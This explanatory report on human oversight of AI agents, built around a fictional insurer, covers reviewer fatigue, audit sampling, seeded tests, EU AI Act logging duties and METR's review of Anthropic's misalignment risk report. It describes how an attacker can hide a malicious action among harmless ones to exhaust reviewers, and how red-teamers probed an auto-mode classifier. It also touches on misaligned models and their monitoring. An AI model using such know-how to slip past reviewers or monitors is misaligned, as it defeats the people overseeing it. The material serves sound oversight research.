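For cases that nobody reviews, the second term is zero. The estimate is unbiased even if the guesses are poor, because its unbiasedness depends only on the chances of review that the auditor set in advance. On a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, the more common approach of correcting an AI judge with one overall pair of error rates misestimated an agent's success rate by as much as 25 percentage points on average. With random human audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 percentage points. The difference arose because the judge made more mistakes on some kinds of task than on others, and the mix of tasks varied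 between agents.

These corrections require a record of each case's chance of selection. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) recommends logging that chance with every case and keeping a minimum audit rate within each segment, such as a language or customer type, since an acceptable overall rate can hide a group that nobody checks. Cases that reviewers open on a hunch are worth reading but should stay out of the estimate, because the reviewers may have relied on information that the records lack. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

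### Why more review can catch less

The insurer could send its reviewers all 935 flags and ask them to work faster instead of adopting the second stage. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that this can make a system less safe. Turan selected 125 actions of a coding agent, deliberately including many hard cases, and labelled each one safe, needing approval or forbidden. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent every action above a threshold to a reviewer.

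The reviewer was a formula. It caught every dangerous action until it reached its capacity, C, and then became less reliable with each further review:

reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer would catch half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan tried every threshold and recorded the share of dangerous actions that got through.

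| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. Under a policy that escalated 26%, the attack began to work only after the attacker had added about 100.

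The results follow largely from the formula, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted the formula to data from real people. The results also depend on dangerous actions coming late in the queue. If the insurer's reviewers read the highest scores first, extra low-scoring flags would tire them only after they had dealt with the most suspicious cases. Reviewers can't do this when an agent needs immediate answers, because its requests arrive in whatever order the work produces them.

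A study with real people suggests that reviewers may miss dangerous requests even before they tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, when Turan's fresh reviewer would catch everything, and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

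The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk, and Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the gap is too large for either fact to explain easily. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Plans may need changing more often, or people may think harder about one substantial decision than about each of a long series of small ones. The insurer could test the second explanation by asking for approval once per claim instead of once per action.

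Reviewers' habits may also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

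Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. Reviewers may have commented less because the code improved. To interpret a fall in its own override rate, the insurer has to check whether reviewers still catch known errors, for instance by seeding test cases. If they catch fewer as the day goes on, the insurer's real capacity is below 300 and the threshold should rise.

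### Changing the policy and undoing the change

A new threshold or rule can do as much damage as a faulty software update, so the insurer should treat it with similar care. The log already records which version of the policy applied to each action. For every new version, the insurer should also record the reason for the change, the evidence for it and the person who approved it.

How much testing a change needs depends on what has changed. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish three cases, which apply to the insurer as follows:

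| Change | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Reviews become more expensive, or the target rises | Recalculate the threshold from existing records |
| Definition of success | A refusal must now cite the relevant clause | Score the saved runs again, if they contain enough detail |
| Agent, tools or type of work | The provider updates the model | Run the agent again and repeat the whole test |

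A trial on past data should include cases that the people who wrote the change have never seen. Anthropic did this when it hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks it had kept secret. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The insurer should likewise count both the errors a change fixes and those it introduces, since the total can improve even when a new kind of failure appears.

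The insurer can then run version 13 beside version 12 for two weeks, logging version 13's decisions but acting only on version 12's. If the results are still good, version 13 can start deciding a tenth of the claims and later the rest. The insurer should also confirm that its controls still work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. To test for this, the insurer can have a reviewer reject a harmless trial payment and check that the bank never receives it.

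If version 13 turns out badly, the insurer can restore version 12 within minutes, but this only affects later actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and judged that restoring the agents' own earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Restoring version 12 also doesn't recover money already paid out, so the insurer should use the saved scores to list every payment that version 13 released and version 12 would have held, and review those first.

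Policy changes can also give the agent more or less autonomy. *Hedwig* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, decides how much to allow based partly on approval records. In one test, a simulated user who had approved 95% of requests got fewer check-ins on low-risk plans, although signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, still stopped the agent. Approval rates are weak evidence for such a decision, because a high rate may only mean that nobody was reading the requests. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

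Audited results are a better basis. Suppose the insurer wants to let the agent pay storm claims under €200 without review, provided that fewer than one payment in 1,000 is harmful. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen payments and find no harmful ones. With 177 spare reviews a day, that would take 17 days. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's authority to one class of action at a time, without counting success in one class as evidence for another, and always requiring human approval for some actions. A good record on small storm claims would therefore not justify letting the agent refuse claims or pay large ones.

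The insurer should also decide in advance what would end this autonomy. Reasonable triggers include a single severe error, a drift alarm that nobody can explain, an audited error rate above the limit, and any change to the underlying model. Turan adds that the person who delegates a class of decisions must be able to take it back at any time. But this requires enough reviewers. If the agent makes 600 small storm payments a day, returning them all to human approval would alone give the reviewers twice as much work as they can do. The policy should therefore state which payments will be delayed and how long customers may have to wait for them.

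## Testing whether human review is real

The insurer's estimates of missed harm, and its plans to give the agent more freedom, assume that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they read one. The log can't confirm this, because it records "approved" whether a reviewer studied an invoice for five minutes or barely looked at it. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. They warn that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is strong or the review is ceremonial.

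### What policies expect of reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 laws, guidelines and manuals with research on how people work with algorithms.

| What the document relies on | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---:|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human step is enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 | People often depart from it in the wrong cases |
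| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines the term, and its usual ingredients either fail to help or are very hard to achieve |

Green cites evidence that people defer to algorithms both too much and too little. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were among the exceptions, overriding many of their algorithm's errors.

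The 41 documents are not a random sample, and ten of them concern two kinds of controversial American risk assessment. Many of the algorithms predicted something that nobody could check at the time, such as whether a defendant would be arrested again. The insurer's reviewers can often look up the answer, for instance by comparing an account number with the customer's file. Their task may therefore be easier than a judge's, but the insurer still has to show that they make these checks.

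Green wants public agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. He doesn't recommend removing people from decisions, but his proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that relies on the reviewers.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, respond to such criticism by specifying what an effective overseer needs. They give four conditions, which apply to the insurer as follows:

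- Causal power: a rejection really stops the payment.
- Epistemic access: the reviewer sees the invoice and knows what the policy covers.
- Self-control: the reviewer can stay attentive and act on a decision.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to prevent harm, not just to clear the queue.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that stimulating work and some autonomy could help people stay attentive and motivated. These conditions describe what reviewers need but don't show that reviewers usually have it, so they don't refute Green's evidence. They do help explain why a particular review fails, for example when the "reject" button does nothing and more training wouldn't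 help.

### Indicators and how they mislead

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is an analysis, without new experiments, that matches conditions for effective review with indicators an organisation can measure. The insurer could take a few indicators, such as review time, straight from its log. Most of the others require extra work, such as planting errors, holding halt drills or asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the agent's answer.

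Review time is the easiest signal to collect. A very short time can expose a bad review, since nobody can check a four-page invoice in three seconds, but a longer time doesn't confirm a good one, because the reviewer may have opened the case and then answered the telephone. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. A mean of 48 seconds over 300 cases could come from 270 reviews of five seconds and 30 of about seven minutes. That might be sensible if the 30 cases were the difficult ones, so the insurer should compare review time with the length and difficulty of each case. Ghanem also suggests monitoring the queue. If it grows while reviews get shorter, reviewers are probably hurrying.

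The override rate means little until the insurer compares it with the agent's measured error rate. If 12 of 300 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who rejects only two has missed at least ten errors. But a matching rate doesn't prove good review. A reviewer who catches six of the errors and wrongly rejects six sound proposals has the same 4% override rate as one who catches all 12 errors. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is fair over a long period but not over a short one. If 1% of proposals are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of finding nothing to reject in 50 cases (0.99⁵⁰).

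The insurer can also have two people judge the same cases separately. Suppose each rejects 12 of 300, and only three of the rejections coincide. They agree on 282 cases, or 94%, which sounds good. Yet two people who each rejected 4% of cases at random would agree on 92.3%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.940 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.22

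Zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. So these reviewers are applying quite different standards, or at least one of them is guessing.

High agreement can also mislead, because both reviewers may miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a second check depends on how often it misses the cases that the first check missed. Suppose half of all errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 35%. Each reviewer then misses 20% of errors overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors. The true figure is (0.05² + 0.35²) / 2 = 6.25%, even if the two never talk to each other, because the same cases are hard for both.

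Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands shows the same pattern between people and software. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands overall, but only six (5%) of the 116 that auto mode's classifier let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% with the classifier alone to only 89.6%.

For a more demanding indicator, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. The insurer could show them the claim and the policy but hide the proposed decision. Suppose the agent is wrong in 100 cases. If reviewers get 70 right at first but only 45 after reading the agent's answer, they can find errors but give way to the agent. If they get only 45 right at the start, they need better information or training. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance, but treats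 the benefit of recording a judgement first as a hypothesis to test. Reviewers can defeat the measure by entering a quick guess and waiting for the agent's answer. Recording a judgement first makes every review take longer, so the insurer might do this for 20 random cases a day.

Halt drills directly test whether staff have the causal power to stop the agent. The claims agent takes about seven actions a minute, so a halt that takes ten minutes allows about 70 more actions. An announced drill at eleven in the morning measures the best case. It also leaves out the time needed to notice a problem, which may be most of the delay in a real incident, because the clock starts only when somebody gives the order. The insurer should hold some drills without warning, start the clock at a simulated alarm, and stop it when the payment system confirms that nothing more is going out. Even then, a person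 who readily halts the agent in a drill may hesitate when a halt would delay real customers.

### Seeded test cases

These indicators cannot measure how many errors reviewers catch, because nobody knows the right answer for most cases. A seeded test case has a known error, so supervisors can check whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security already does this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener soon learns that the threat was artificial, and supervisors learn how often screeners notice such images. Screeners also get practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see.

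A fake claim is harder to make than a fake X-ray because its details have to match across several documents and databases. At the insurer, somebody outside the review team could take a settled claim, replace the names, and plant one error, such as a stranger's bank account or a refusal based on a clause that isn't in the policy. A second expert would confirm that a reviewer could find the error using the information on the screen. The case would then enter the ordinary queue at a random time.

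The software must block the payment whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic took a similar precaution by changing only the text its testers saw, so that approval never ran the dangerous command. The insurer should also record a hash of the seed list in its audit log before the test begins. Otherwise, a manager could later remove missed cases from the list and report a better result.

Ghanem recommends including comparable cases without errors. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error, so the insurer also needs to count false rejections. It could multiply the share of seeded errors caught by the share of error-free cases approved, as Guan and colleagues do for AI monitors.

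Suppose the insurer seeds five cases a day for ten days and its reviewers catch 45 of the 50. The catch rate is 90%, but with so few cases it is uncertain. A common formula for the 95% interval, due to Wilson, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the monitor sends reviewers 83 harmful actions a day, they may be approving between 4 and 18 of them.

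Catching all 50 seeds rules out only miss rates above about 6%, because reviewers who miss 6% of errors still have a 4.5% chance of a perfect score (0.94⁵⁰). To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, the insurer would need about 200 seeds before the change and 200 after it. At five seeds a day, each set would take 40 working days.

Scores for individual reviewers are even less reliable. If ten people share the 50 seeded errors, each gets five, and someone who catches 90% of errors has a 41% chance of missing at least one. A manager who reprimanded everyone with a miss would mostly be reprimanding people who were unlucky.

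The catch rate also depends on which errors the insurer plants. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can test whether seeds are a fair guide:

ρ = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on seeded errors

If reviewers miss 10% of the seeds but 30% of the agent's own errors, ρ is 3 and the seeds make review look far better than it is. This could easily happen, since an agent that has misread a policy may write a fluent justification for its mistake, while a planted wrong account number comes with none. To calculate ρ, the insurer has to investigate a random sample of reviewed cases thoroughly enough to find the errors that reviewers missed. Ghanem advises calculating it separately for each kind of error, because reviewers may be good at spotting forged invoices but bad at spotting wrongful refusals.

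### When reviewers recognise the seeds

Reviewers may learn what a seed looks like. The test team may reuse the same bank, forget to change an old date, or always send its cases after lunch. If reviewers recognise a share s of the seeds and catch all of those, and catch a share c of the errors they don't recognise as tests, the observed catch rate is

s + (1 − s)c

With s at 50% and c at 80%, reviewers catch 90% of the seeds. The insurer's 45 out of 50 would therefore be an overestimate, and the insurer could not tell this from the score.

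The insurer can test whether seeds are recognizable by asking former reviewers to pick them out from a mix of seeds and ordinary cases. If they do better than chance, the seeds need to look more like ordinary cases. The insurer can also compare catch rates on old seeds and newly written ones of similar difficulty. A rate of 95% on old seeds and 75% on new ones would suggest that staff have learned the old ones. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and rotating them.

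Reviewers who know that tests exist can behave differently even if they never recognise a particular seed. Knowing may make them more vigilant. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was consistently reliable and recovered when its reliability varied. But the catch rate then measures how reviewers perform when they expect tests, so the insurer can't assume that they will stay as careful if it later stops seeding to save time.

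### Experiments on people who check agents

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once and could read a detailed trace of each. They and the agent failed in 10 of 12 attempts at comparing the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. One participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes, and believed the log when it listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

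The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

For the final study, the researchers built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to be meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, an insurer that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new display a clear success.

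*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Each completed six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions. In one task, the code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

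Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---:|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. A supervisor who counted any extra check as proof of review would have reported 92%. Most of the losses came from checks that could not have revealed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, people had the evidence but misread it.

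Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. Of 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught and one rated themselves less thorough. An insurer could ask reviewers for such ratings, though the ratings would probably stop being informative once they affected anyone's pay.

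People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the difference may be time spent on the repair, so the result doesn't show that slower review would have caught more defects. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, 62% compared with 43%. Software that measures attention by keystrokes could therefore underrate people who stop to think.

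Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with agent tools made no detectable difference. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A team could therefore greatly raise or lower its reported catch rate through its choice of planted defects, which is a good reason to have someone else choose them.

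A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. Results also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their scores. One said this made them suspect "a trap" and check more thoroughly. Practice may explain part of the gain.

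These were short exercises with planted defects, and some participants said they would have tried harder if more had been at stake. The study is better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails in real work.

### Interruptions by experienced users

Data from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. According to *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, new users let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users, where a turn is the agent's work between one instruction and the next stop.

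Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking every action and step in when something needs correcting. This would be a reasonable way to use limited attention. Claude Code's users once approved 93% of requests, and someone who approves that many may lose little protection by turning the requests off.

The same figures also fit growing reliance. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt, but a user on auto-approval has to interrupt, so some of the rise in interruptions may be objections that people used to make at the prompt. Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions, in which case interruptions per action could fall even as interruptions per turn rise. If new users interrupt five of 100 turns with ten actions each, that is five interruptions per 1,000 actions. If experienced users interrupt nine of 100 turns with 20 actions each, that is 4.5 per 1,000.

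The comparison may also involve different kinds of people. Anthropic's chart of auto-approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent from the start. Manual approval was also the default, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the auto-approval setting. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. That suggests reliance on the agent, unless many of those users were working in isolated environments where it could do little damage.

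To tell the two explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know which turns contained a serious error. If experienced users interrupted 60% of faulty turns and 8% of sound ones, they would be supervising attentively. If they interrupted 9% of both, their interruptions would be unrelated to the errors. Following the same people over time on similar tasks, counting refusals and interruptions together, and recording how much harm occurred before each interruption would also help. Anthropic could plant harmless errors in auto-approved sessions to have known faults to test against. The coding experiment gives some reason to expect a mixed result, in which people interrupt when something visibly breaks but miss errors that look like success.

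Later figures won't be directly comparable, because Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for many users in August 2026.

### Gaming the measures and watching the reviewers

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If the insurer requires at least 60 seconds per case, reviewers can leave the case open for a minute. If it expects them to override 4% of decisions, they can reject a few harmless claims each day, at the customers' expense. Two reviewers whose bonus depends on agreement can confer on their decisions.

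Managers can also game the measures, and they have more ways to do it. They can plant easy errors, send the planted errors to their best reviewers, or warn the team that a drill is coming. Requiring the insurer to report its catch rate to a regulator would increase the temptation.

Several indicators are harder to game than one, especially if gaming one worsens another. Rejecting more claims raises the catch rate but also raises false rejections, which the control cases reveal. Waiting a minute on every case lengthens the queue without catching more seeded cases. The insurer can also use the numbers to find causes and not to set individual pay. If every reviewer misses the same kind of forged invoice, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the training than the individual reviewers.

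This measurement adds to the surveillance of reviewers that a complete log already makes possible. Reviewers who expect blame for delays may approve doubtful claims, and those who expect blame for every seeded error they miss may reject sound ones. Either would weaken the self-control and fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues consider essential. Kasneci and Kasneci include organisational protection among the things reviewers need to judge independently.

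The insurer can learn most of what it needs with less surveillance. It can tell staff that seeded cases exist without saying when they will come, give each person their own results privately, and report only team totals to managers. Five seeded cases per person are too few to rank people fairly. The insurer has even less reason to track reviewers' eyes or heartbeats, since Dissanayake and colleagues recorded both and found that neither reliably showed whether a person had caught the defect.

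## Legal duties and independent checks

The insurer decides which records to keep and how to test its reviewers, and nobody outside the company has seen the results. A law can remove some of that discretion. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs and human oversight, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In the United States, most checks on AI developers still depend on the developers' consent.

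### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims handling. The duties would therefore probably not apply to the fictional claims agent, although they would apply to an agent that priced health cover. The examples below assume that Annex III also lists claims handling.

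| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
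| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

An insurer that buys a finished claims agent is a deployer. If it builds its own agent on another company's language model and uses it under its own name, it is also a provider, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. It would then have every duty in the table and could not blame that company for missing logs.

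The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" automatic logging throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. Providers have to work out for themselves which events those are. Only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database, does the article give a minimum list:

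- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- who verified the result

The explicit duty to log the reviewer's identity therefore applies only to this one kind of system. In the kitchen claim, the provider could argue that what the reviewer saw and decided was not a "relevant" event, although the insurer would struggle to monitor its reviewers without a record of it. The article also doesn't require a hash chain or any other protection against later changes to the logs.

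Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate. A regulator could use the word "effectively" in Article 14 to ask for results on seeded test cases, but an insurer could try to satisfy it with job descriptions and training certificates.

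Six months is a short time to keep logs, because an insurer that deleted its logs after that could not compare this January's decisions with last January's. Other laws may require a longer period, and data protection law may require some details to be deleted sooner. The Act does not specify how much content a log must contain. If the insurer kept full documents for 90 days and basic fields for five years, a regulator would have to decide whether the documents were part of the log.

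Article 72 requires the provider to have a written plan for monitoring the system after sale, and to use data from deployers and elsewhere to check that the system still complies. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring drift detection, though it does not prescribe a test. Under Article 73, the provider has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

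Most of the claims agent's 100 harmful actions a day would never lead to such a report. "Serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A €2,400 payment on a forged invoice is unlikely to qualify. Refusing valid claims from one ethnic group could, but somebody would have to calculate totals across claims to see it. The final deadline runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors badly may report fewer incidents.

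For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system before sale, and no outside body has to approve it. National authorities can later demand the logs if they give reasons, and must keep any trade secrets confidential. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But in practice, outsiders might not read an insurer's log until someone complains.

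These requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the article. The EU postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027. Systems already in use on the start date generally come under the rules only after a significant change in their design. An insurer whose AI agent was already in use by then would have to notice that the provider had replaced the underlying model, then consider whether the replacement counts as such a change.

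### Standards for logs

Because the articles are so general, providers are likely to rely on technical standards for the details. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 24970, which circulated as a draft international standard in 2025, covers event logging in AI systems. It describes common capabilities and an information model, meaning a shared way to structure log entries, for use alongside a risk management process. prEN 18229-1, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The "pr" marks a document that is not yet final. It makes sense to treat the three subjects together because reviewers depend on both what the log records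 and what the screen shows them. A common log structure would also help an auditor compare two insurers.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guides to the EU AI Act, with separate volumes on records, human oversight, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The guides treat record-keeping as a task with its own procedures rather than as a by-product of software development. They are not binding, so an insurer that follows them would not get the legal benefit of following a harmonised standard.

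### Guidance and bills in the United States

No US federal law creates a comparable chain of duties. NIST's work on monitoring, including the six categories of Rao and colleagues, is guidance that companies may ignore. A California law signed in 2025 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. That law concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not cover an insurer's wrongful refusals.

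Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. They could compare a developer's public statements with its internal records, to the extent that the final text gave them access. Most of that draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

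American authorities can still demand records after something has gone wrong, but only records the company has already made. According to TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence includes notes that OpenAI's agents had left for future versions of themselves.

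Frontier developers have also made voluntary promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. How much an evaluator can find out depends on the terms of each engagement.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that their developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

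Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims cover how likely various kinds of misalignment are, and how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if the models are misaligned. Anthropic calls successful mitigation only "somewhat likely" for undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models, including automated checks of past sessions and classifiers that block actions.

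The METR reviewers based their review only on the internal version of this report and did not examine the underlying records. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

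These reasons matter more for the future than the rating does. Limited capability is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Evidence that safeguards work would stay reassuring for longer, but the reviewers found it lacking.

Their doubt about the methods also reduces how much anyone can learn from a reassuring result. Suppose an outsider starts out 80% sure that the risk is low, and that the company's methods would report "low" 90% of the time if this were true. If the methods would also report "low" in 60% of cases where the risk was high, the report raises the outsider's confidence only to 86%:

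0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.86

If a company's tests would wrongly report "low" in only 10% of high-risk cases, a "low" result would raise the probability that the risk is low to 97%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a reviewer has to ask what the tests would have found if the company had been wrong.

The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, and they could not have discovered the error from that report. The reviewers may also have had an incomplete view, since they saw only the examples that Anthropic had put in its internal report.

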